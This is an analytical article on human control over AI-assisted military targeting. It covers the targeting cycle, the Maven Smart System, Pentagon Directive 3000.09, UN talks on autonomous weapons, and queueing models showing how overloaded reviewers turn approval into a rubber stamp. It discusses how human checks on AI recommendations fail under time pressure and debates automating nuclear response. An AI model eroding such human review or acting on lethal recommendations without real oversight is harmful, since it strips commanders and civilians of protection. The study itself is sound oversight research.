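# Human-Machine Teaming in Military Decisions: Human Control When People Cannot Keep Pace

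## How people and machines share a military decision

In human-machine teaming, people share the work of making and carrying out decisions with software or robots. Armed forces use it in logistics, planning and maintenance, but most of the debate concerns its use in deciding what to strike. Software now sorts through drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications, marks possible targets, ranks them and suggests a weapon. A person then approves or refuses the strike. Soldiers, lawyers, engineers and psychologists disagree about how much that approval is worth when the software works faster than anyone can check it.

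### One recommendation, from detection to strike

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target, through checking and approval, to the strike and its assessment. Software might find a possible target, for example, by flagging a warehouse as an ammunition store. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' targeting manual, divides the cycle into six phases.

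In phase 1, before the software does anything, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, sets the objectives, the kinds of target that matter and the people who may approve them. In phase 2, a computer-vision model (software that recognises objects in images) picks the warehouse out of satellite imagery and labels it. An analyst confirms or corrects the label and opens an electronic folder for the evidence. If the commander sees a high risk that the staff have misread what the building is for, intelligence agencies can check the file. This step, called vetting, is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies too much. A board then validates the target by assessing whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the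 orders that govern when troops may use force. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places. If the warehouse passes all these checks, it goes onto a draft list of targets in order of priority.

In phase 3, specialists work out which weapon would work against the target and what harm it might do to people and buildings nearby. Software has done some of these calculations for years. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) names one program that estimates the effect of weapons and another that estimates collateral damage. Under the US manual, a casualty estimate cannot settle the matter by itself, and if the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president. In phase 4, the commander approves, changes or rejects the list, and planners assign aircraft to it. In phase 5, the unit plans its mission,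 confirms that the target is still valid, and fires. In phase 6, analysts assess the damage, and their findings are used in the next round of targeting.

If the software had instead flagged a missile launcher on a lorry, the staff would have used a faster process, which the manual calls dynamic targeting. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The staff usually complete them within the current 24 hours, with several running at once. They make the same checks on law and collateral damage, but in much less time. If the aircraft that spots the launcher also carries weapons, the manual provides for "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

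Ekelhof, who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners and sat in on targeting courses and exercises, reports that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Analyzing a single system of targets, such as an enemy's fuel supply, can take months. Most choices about targets are therefore made before anyone touches a weapon, and a person who controls only the decision to fire controls only a small, final part of the process. Ekelhof concludes that the debate should focus more on autonomous targeting than on autonomous weapons. The fieldwork predates the current generation of software, but the point still applies because the new tools are used in exactly the phases Ekelhof singled out.

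### Where support ends and the weapon begins

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts support systems by what they produce. Some organise past data to describe a situation. Others make predictions, for instance by using a person's contacts to estimate whether that person belongs to an armed group. A third kind recommends a course of action, which means that much of the choosing has happened before a person sees the result.

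Formally, a decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon because a human must approve each recommendation. But if an officer approves every recommendation within ten seconds and never opens the target folder, the same buildings would be hit without the officer, only slightly sooner. The software is still legally classified as decision support, but it has the effects of an autonomous weapon with a short delay. Nadibaidze and colleagues call this the risk of people becoming "rubber stamps", and they do not assume that "support" systems actually support the people who use them.

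But a high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened. An officer who approves 98 recommendations out of 100 may be paying little attention, or the recommendations may be very good. To tell which, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong and whether the officer caught them. Researchers can set up laboratory experiments so that they have this information, but armies at war seldom have it at the time.

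The line between human and machine control is also unclear in weapons that can operate automatically. Ekelhof points to defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot missile battery, which for decades have been able to search for, track and engage incoming threats in a fully automatic mode while their crews watch.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements place the human in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop supervises and can stop the system, and a human out of the loop has no part once the system is running. The warehouse commander is in the loop, and a Patriot crew in automatic mode is on it. Some aircraft release decoy flares automatically when they detect a threat. The crew's only part may be to set a consent switch at the start of the mission, which puts them nearly out of the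 loop.

The first two positions differ in what happens when the officer does nothing. If the officer is distracted, the strike goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it. This is the best argument for requiring approval even where approval has become a habit.

The labels have limits, however. Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, in a UK government concept note of May 2024, prefer a sliding scale from human-only to machine-only decisions, along which time, data, law, risk and trust can all move a given case. Each label also describes only one point in a long chain of decisions. The officer who approves a strike is in the loop for that decision but not for the sorting that came before it, so nobody signs off on the vehicles a model failed to mark, or on the reason it ranked one building first and another fortieth. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that several such systems may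 feed one another before a person sees a result, and that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement.

### Authority and the ability to use it

Formal authority is the decision-making power that law, doctrine or orders give a person. Practical ability to intervene is having the time, information, skill and means to change or stop what the system is about to do. In a video that DefenseScoop reported in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and that AI tools can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. The first statement is a promise about formal authority, while the second concerns time, which affects the practical ability to intervene. Control improves if the officer can use the hours saved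 on gathering data to think, but it probably doesn't if the strike simply comes hours earlier.

Suppose a major on a night shift has full authority to reject any target. The screen shows a building inside a coloured box, the words "ammunition store" and a ranked list of aircraft, the first of which can strike in nine minutes. Thirty more recommendations are waiting. There could be good reasons to refuse this one. The image may be old, a clinic may have moved into the ground floor, or the model may tend to confuse grain sacks with crates. None of that is on the screen, and checking would take an hour and a call to another headquarters. The major can refuse at any moment but cannot tell from the screen which of the thirty-one recommendations to refuse.

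This officer needs both more information than the box provides and enough time to consider it. Such problems are why many governments and campaigners ask for meaningful human control, which means that human control over force must be real and not a formality. Definitions differ. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, in *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), found that most parties to the international talks agreed that control must be more than a chance to abort at the final moment, but could not agree on what it should be instead.

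Even an officer with time and data can trust a machine too much or too little. Psychologists call the first error automation bias, which means following a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. For example, an analyst might accept the label "ammunition store" although a fresh photograph shows market stalls in the yard. The second error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been right. An analyst might ignore a correct warning today because the software mistook a bus for a launcher last week. Training against one error can encourage the other, since a lecture on the software's mistakes may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

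### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented support system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, an American software platform that came out of Project Maven. The Pentagon began that project in 2017 to analyze drone footage with computer vision. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the platform works. It puts many sources of intelligence on one map; Central Command's version drew on 179 in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, showing the time to strike, the distance and the fuel needed. The user picks an option, orders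 the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Language models, added later, let users ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. The model can change while the people on the team stay the same. These functions ran on Anthropic's Claude until a contract dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove it.

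The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after a war with Iran in which it helped US forces strike thousands of targets. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the user figures, which Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, use the system, as do NATO allies. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that its use is also spreading beyond targeting to supply, readiness and budgets.

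Mande and Allen write in their CSIS explainer that the platform can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but their figures measure speed and output, not rigor or judgment. They also draw heavily on Palantir's own documents and on official demonstrations, in which the platform always puts its yellow box around the right object.

### Why armed forces want speed

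Militaries use machines partly because they collect more data than people can analyse. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that by 2019 US drones in the Middle East had recorded more than 4 million hours of video, and that before Project Maven people had to analyse such footage by hand. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's first director, recalled that analysts used to spend about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest on getting the data.

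Competition is another motive. Officers often think in terms of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. They expect the side that completes the loop faster to leave the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, accordingly plans in its 2026 AI strategy to use AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the last steps leading up to a strike. In a memo to commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Secretary Pete Hegseth goes further, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what its users intend. The statement is unusually frank about priorities, but it does not establish how large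 either risk is.

The number of targets also makes human review difficult. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from a London defence institute, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock. If one person spent ten minutes on each target, the work would take 500 hours a day, which would require more than sixty people working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else. A large headquarters could find that many people, but much of the software's appeal is that it needs fewer. A July 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an exercise in which a team of 20 did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

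All of these reasons for teaming also make the machine harder to check. Walker and Smeddle argue for teaming because data arrives faster and in greater quantity than humans can take in, but they also require the human overseer to understand how the machine reached its decision. Both positions are sensible, but if nobody can get through the data, nobody can check the machine that way. A check has to take some other form, such as testing the software beforehand, consulting a second source, examining a sample closely, or setting a rule that slows down doubtful cases.

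### The question and the evidence

When software finds, ranks and recommends targets faster than people can check them, the human who holds the decision may no longer be able to understand, refuse or stop what it proposes. Some researchers argue that this depends on the joint system, meaning the human, the algorithm and their interaction, which should be designed and tested as a whole. In their view, a competent officer and a good algorithm can still work badly together.

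The evidence comes from very different kinds of sources. Laws and military orders establish who must decide, but not whether that person had enough time. Mathematical models predict what happens when recommendations arrive faster than people can review them, but the results depend on assumptions about the reviewers. Design studies propose screens and procedures that might help. Controlled experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, because the experimenter knows which advice was wrong, but the participants are often volunteers and no lives are at stake. Military trials test officers using real software against a fictional enemy, and the armed forces choose which results to publish. Investigators could reconstruct decisions almost second by second after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 and Patriot batteries hit allied aircraft in 2003, but these were only decisions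 that had ended in disaster. Users' accounts and strike records from Gaza, Somalia, Syria and Iran are the closest to direct evidence of wartime decisions, but outsiders can verify very little of them.

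## What laws and military rules require of the human

An officer who approves a strike must follow treaty law and national policy. Until 2026, some American officers also used software whose maker set its own limits. These rules establish who decides, but none sets a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, limits how many one person may handle in a shift, or requires a test of whether that person can spot and refuse a bad one. Some come much closer to such requirements than others, and in 2026 diplomats at the United Nations weakened the draft that might have come closest.

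### The duties to verify and to stop

The main legal duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and they may not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it later "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts a similar duty to take feasible precautions.

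Article 57 applies to the decision regardless of the tools used to make it, so a commander using Maven has the same duties as one using paper maps. The label "ammunition store" on a screen is one piece of evidence. If the commander can open a recent photograph of the building with one click, checking it is feasible, and a commander who doesn't has probably failed to verify the target.

What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances. A protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" at the time, taking military considerations into account. A ship's crew with forty seconds before a missile arrives can verify very little, and the law does not require more. A headquarters that decides to approve a thousand targets in a day also has little time for each one, but only because it chose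 that pace. Article 57 does not address whether a pace that an army sets for itself lowers the standard. The stricter reading, that it does not, is more convincing, because if the staff could have waited an hour and checked, then checking was feasible. But a commander can nearly always give a military reason for hurrying, and the article provides no numerical standard for judging that reason.

The duty to cancel also has a gap, because it applies only once a problem becomes apparent. An officer who opens the target folder and finds a clinic on the ground floor must call off or rethink the strike, but one who approves it after ten seconds never learns of the clinic, so the duty is not triggered. The protocol partly makes up for this by requiring attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a house, a school or a place of worship as civilian. However, an officer who sees only a label on a screen has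 little basis for doubt.

Article 36 of the same protocol applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review would be a natural time to test people and software together, for example by having officers use the real screen with a few wrong targets planted in the list. However, the article does not prescribe a method, and states do not have to publish their reviews. It is also unclear whether software that only makes recommendations counts as a means or method of warfare, and a legal review of a missile does not assess the software that ranks its targets.

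### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment in this sense does not require manual control, so a commander who decides where, when and why to release a weapon has exercised it even if the weapon then picks its own target.

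The directive requires senior officials to review and approve the systems it covers before development and again before fielding. It does not ban autonomous weapons, though people sometimes read it that way. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

The technical requirements are more useful. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or seek further input from the operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must test it again. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and the military must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Of the current rules, these come closest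 to testing whether a person can intervene in practice. But a system could meet all of them and still give an operator who understands the display only eight seconds to read it.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, which appears to leave Maven outside it. A missile that an officer fires on Maven's recommendation is covered, but as a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one that engages only targets a human operator has selected. Such a weapon may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and prioritise them, as long as the operator decides which to select. The directive sets no standard for how much thought the operator must give to that decision. A major who accepts the first target on a ranked list has therefore made a selection under the directive, and the separate program that produced the list does not have to pass any of the directive's tests.

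The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline passed in early September, and Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reported on 27 September that the new version had not appeared. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a modest revision, arguing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A clearer definition of autonomy would matter less to the officer at the screen than extending the testing rules to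 the software that makes the list.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November, covers decision-support systems but is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to test military AI throughout its life and to train the people who use or approve it, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Such training is useful, but it does not give an officer with thirty recommendations waiting more time to review them.

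### How the UN wording changed

Efforts to write a binding international rule have mainly gone through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems grew out of informal meetings that began in 2014. Campaigners wanted the group to adopt "meaningful human control", a phrase that philosophers have tried to define through specific conditions. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia, the United States and others consider existing law sufficient. Their opponents see a gap in accountability because the law places duties on states and people but not on machines.

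By 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was working with a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that he asked delegates, among other things, whether the phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If so, a commander may set the area, the hours and the types of target, then let the weapon operate on its own. Setting those limits can give the commander real control in an empty stretch of sea, but much less in a town, where a target's use can change within an hour.

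The chair also moved the phrase from the draft's part on existing legal obligations to the part on special measures for autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move matters because, in its old place, the phrase implied that the law already required such control.

Under the 18 December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states were to ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of lethal autonomous weapons. Separate clauses covered biased data and automation bias, and the second required states to take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias as far as possible. The British campaign group Article 36 (2025) had called automation bias "a completely different issue" from harmful bias in the system, because it can reduce human decision-making to a formality. Stop Killer Robots, an international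 coalition, likewise regards it as a threat to meaningful human control. The distinction is right, because an officer could still approve whatever a model produced even if engineers had removed all bias from its data. The clause therefore addressed the right problem, but it set no measurable error rate or test, and a state could have claimed to comply by adding an hour to a training course.

The draft of July 2026 was firmer. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised the draft's four practical measures for implementing human judgement and control and its demand for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The functions that identify, select and engage targets had to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people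 and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects can gain and lose military status, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Limiting the types of target would therefore reduce how much anyone has to judge in the last minute before a strike, which may protect civilians better than a promise of human supervision.

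The draft was weakened most in the last hours of the September session. Citing a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, Yu says that American and Russian diplomats rewrote it over the final 15 hours, in a closed meeting to which each country had brought about ten legal experts. They removed both the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner and a provision for human review before an attack on targets that AI had selected. Neither government nor the UN answered the newspaper's questions, but the ICRC's paper does confirm that the July draft contained the reliability requirement. The provision on human review would have come closest to requiring a person in the loop, although there is no sign that it specified how long the review should take.

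The wording on control also changed. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The new phrase was "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to control. According to United Nations transcripts, Greece's delegate preferred the old wording but accepted the new one on the understanding that humans exercise the control. Türkiye read the phrase more narrowly, stating that it creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Both countries could join the consensus because the phrase allows both readings.

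The report that the group adopted on 4 September may cover more than its drafts did. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly effect, without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the looser wording could cover parts of a network that are not weapons, such as a sensor or an analysis program whose output may feed an autonomous weapon. States might then have to conduct Article 36 reviews of some targeting software that can now go unreviewed. Sari doubts that the drafters clearly intended this, and the chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old. Even on Sari's reading, software that feeds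 only weapons under human command would fall outside the description.

### The review conference of November 2026

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the September report as incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

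The UN arms conference in November 2026 did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the final night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and that mention had been removed. Løvold supports a treaty and was disappointed, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same result. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. Switzerland, whose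 ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Even a treaty might have done little for the officer at the screen, because the talks concern weapons that can attack without human intervention. The officer does intervene, but may do so without exercising real judgment.

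### A company's terms and two presidents' promises

Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven under terms of use that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. In early 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to revise those terms, and the dispute led to Claude's removal from the platform. OpenAI reportedly reached an agreement under which its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required. The strength of that limit depends on what the underlying rules require, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" judgment.

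The dispute was over autonomous weapons, but the best-known military use of Claude was decision support. According to Yu, the Washington Post reported that US forces used the model to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, though many people may have shared the work of checking them. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover this use as long as a person approves each strike, so Anthropic's limit and the Pentagon's directive allowed much the same uses. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June memorandum bars companies from disabling models that the government has already deployed. This has further weakened private control over military use. There is a fair argument for the rule, since a supplier that can switch off a model during an operation has a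 power over the armed forces that no voter gave it. But the rule leaves the government as the only judge of how its forces use the software.

Governments have also made promises to each other. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Public support for the principle from two rivals is a good sign, but it requires almost nothing yet, because even an officer who approves a strike every ten seconds would meet it.

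### Should a rule contain a number?

There are serious arguments for flexible wording. A ship's defensive gun has seconds to stop a missile, while planners may study a warehouse for weeks. A ten-minute minimum for human review would leave the ship undefended, and a minimum short enough for the ship, such as five seconds, would not protect the people living next to the warehouse. An officer can also satisfy a ten-minute minimum without opening the target folder. In a forum that works by consensus, a vague phrase may be the only wording every state will accept.

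A rule that requires appropriate human review but sets no minimum time for it is very hard to break. A headquarters can cut its review time from ten minutes to five, and then to one, without reaching a point where someone has to object. The rule is also meant to restrain the same institutions that want to go faster, and they judge for themselves what is appropriate. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026, months after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their testimony was a warning without measurements, but Congress could write a limit into American law.

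The US military already uses a number to help with a judgment at least as hard. If a strike's expected civilian harm exceeds a threshold, the decision goes to a higher authority. The threshold can vary, and nobody regards it as a complete account of proportionality. A commander could similarly set a minimum review time and a maximum number of targets per officer for each class of target before an operation begins, with an exemption for defensive fire. The directive would keep the word "appropriate", and the limits would give lawyers specific figures to check. A commander under pressure might well loosen the limits during a war, but would have to sign an order that investigators could later find.

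## Models of what happens when recommendations outpace review

A commander who wants to cap the number of targets per officer first needs to know how much review work the software creates. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the load on a review team is the number of recommendations that arrive each hour, multiplied by the hours each review takes and divided by the number of reviewers. If six recommendations arrive each hour, each review takes half an hour and four people are on duty, the load is 6 × 0.5 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and each reviewer is busy three-quarters of the time. If the load is above 1, work arrives faster than the team can finish it, and the backlog grows for as long as recommendations keep arriving at that rate.

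### A thousand recommendations in a day

Suppose software sends a headquarters 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, roughly the number of targets that US forces reportedly identified with Claude on the first day of the war with Iran. If each review takes 30 minutes, the reviews take 500 person-hours in total. That requires at least 21 people reviewing around the clock, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If each review takes 20 seconds, the total is less than six person-hours, and one reviewer on duty at a time could handle them all while being busy for less than a quarter of the day.

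Both headquarters keep up, and both can truthfully report that a human approved every target. The formula takes the length of a review as given and does not measure whether a review of that length can catch a mistake. It is more useful for calculating how much time a given number of reviewers can spend on each target. Five reviewers on duty have 7.2 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. If they spend half an hour on each, they will finish 240 by the end of the day and leave 760 waiting.

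Review takes less time when staff vetted some of the targets before the war. If 800 of the 1,000 already have complete folders and need only a three-minute check that nothing has changed, they take 40 person-hours. The other 200, at half an hour each, take 100. Six people on duty could then handle the review instead of 21. A high number of strikes on one day therefore doesn't prove that reviewers rushed, and anyone judging the pace needs to know how many targets were new. But an old folder saves time only if it is still accurate, and three minutes may not be enough to check that.

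Waits become long even before the load reaches 1, because recommendations arrive unevenly and some take longer to check. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for the average wait to office work that people do with AI:

average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average time the team takes per item

Here v measures how much the review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). If v is 1, the 21 reviewers, who have a load of about 0.99 and together finish a review about every 1.4 minutes, have an average wait of about three hours. With 25 reviewers, the load falls to 0.83 and the wait to about six minutes. These figures are rough, because the formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer and assumes a steady flow that lasts long enough for the queue to settle. Still, adding four people who look superfluous on a staffing chart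 removes nearly the whole wait. This matters most for mobile targets, since a missile launcher on a lorry, unlike a warehouse, will probably have moved within three hours.

### How people cope with a backlog

In practice, review time varies because people under pressure shorten it. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach strategic management and behavioral science at the US Army War College, made this the central point of an essay against the Pentagon's assumption that humans working with AI will outperform either alone.

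Hill and Gerras argue that sensors, autonomous systems and networks increase the number of decisions and make each one more complex and urgent. People cannot slow events down, so a bottleneck forms, and each delay means that the next decision rests on older information. Overloaded people can ask for help, but their colleagues are just as busy, and military culture discourages giving up. Hill and Gerras give three examples of how they expect people to improvise instead.

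An officer may bundle decisions, for instance by approving "air defence sites, northern sector" with one click when the entry contains thirty sites. The headquarters will still say that a human is in the loop, although the officer is now only supervising. An officer may also defer to the machine, as did an Israeli intelligence officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each target. Or an officer may change the machine's settings without permission, by lowering the priority of some decisions, extending deadlines, shortening the on-screen summaries or letting the software handle more cases alone. Each change clears one person's queue but may cause trouble elsewhere. A shorter summary may omit a clinic on the ground floor of a target building, and a strike given lower priority may disrupt the timing of another unit's attack.

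Hill and Gerras offer these as predictions, and apart from the accounts from Gaza they have no data on how often any of them happens. Some bundling is reasonable, since forty lorries in one convoy do not need forty reviews, and a commander may have good reasons to order a change of settings. The damage is greatest when nobody records the shortcut, because the higher headquarters then believes that thirty careful reviews took place. The essay compares this with an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women on a chocolate-wrapping line fall behind and hide the unwrapped chocolates in their clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

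Hill and Gerras attribute the shortcuts to stress, but Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar result with a calm, fully rational reviewer. Their reviewer glances at each piece of AI output, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and checks it only if that probability is above a threshold. The threshold equals the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the reviewer's skill at catching errors and the harm from an error that gets through. As the queue grows, each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so the reviewer's time becomes more valuable and the threshold rises. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky items more common in one numerical example, the threshold rose from about 11 percent to 33 percent, so the reviewer passed items with a 30 percent chance of error that they would have checked before.

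The numbers are only illustrative, but if the mechanism is right, lectures about automation bias will not solve the problem, because even well-trained reviewers check less when the queue is long. The problem may be worse in targeting than in the office work the model describes. In office work, an error that escapes review comes back to the same team as extra work, which gives the team a reason to be careful. Bombing the wrong building doesn't add to the officer's queue, though it may lead to an inquiry years later. The threshold also depends on whose losses the reviewer counts. A headquarters that worries about missed launchers and gives little weight to the people living next to a warehouse will set it high.

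It is also hard for an institution to notice when its reviews get worse. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that an institution learns only of the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 40 of them in half-hour reviews but only five in 20-second reviews. Switching to the shorter reviews then raises wrong strikes from 10 to 45 and reduces recorded errors from 40 to five. A commander who looks only at the record might conclude that the software has improved.

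Some evidence from patent offices suggests that less time leads to worse review. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Patent examiners work in quiet and safety, so the effect may differ in size in a wartime headquarters, but it would be surprising if less time did not also make review worse there.

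### Where the shortage of time comes from

Hill and Gerras's second step holds only if people cannot get more time to decide, and whether they can depends on why time is short. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish inherent from induced time scarcity. Inherent scarcity comes from the threat itself. A nuclear missile typically reaches its target less than 30 minutes after launch, and no order can extend that time. Induced scarcity comes from pressure on people to match the machine's speed. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of Gaza, where reviewers reportedly felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

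Induced scarcity is the only kind that people can choose to remove. A commander can tell the staff to approve fewer targets tomorrow, and a warehouse poses no immediate threat while it waits. Many headquarters face both kinds at once, when the same queue holds a launcher that is about to fire and a warehouse that has stood in the same place for ten years. The launcher's deadline does not justify rushing the decision on the warehouse.

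Some planners hope that AI can also relieve inherent scarcity by detecting a nuclear launch sooner, which would give a country's leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues answer that the leaders' staff would have to spend part of that time checking the machine. If software raised the alarm four minutes earlier but officers needed six extra minutes to confirm it, the leaders would have two minutes less. Even very accurate software will occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, and because real nuclear attacks are rare, an alarm is far more likely to be false than true. The objection holds only if the AI's alarms take longer to check than alarms from existing sensors. Amoroso and colleagues give reasons to expect this, such as the difficulty of seeing why a neural network reached its result, but no measurements.

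Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue for automating the nuclear response because warning time is shrinking. One reason for doubt is that in September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that an AI trained on the doctrine of that period might have decided to launch in crises like this one. Nobody can test that claim, and engineers could build a more cautious machine. But a state whose missile submarines would survive a first strike does not have to respond before the warheads land, so responding within the fixed flight time is partly a policy choice.

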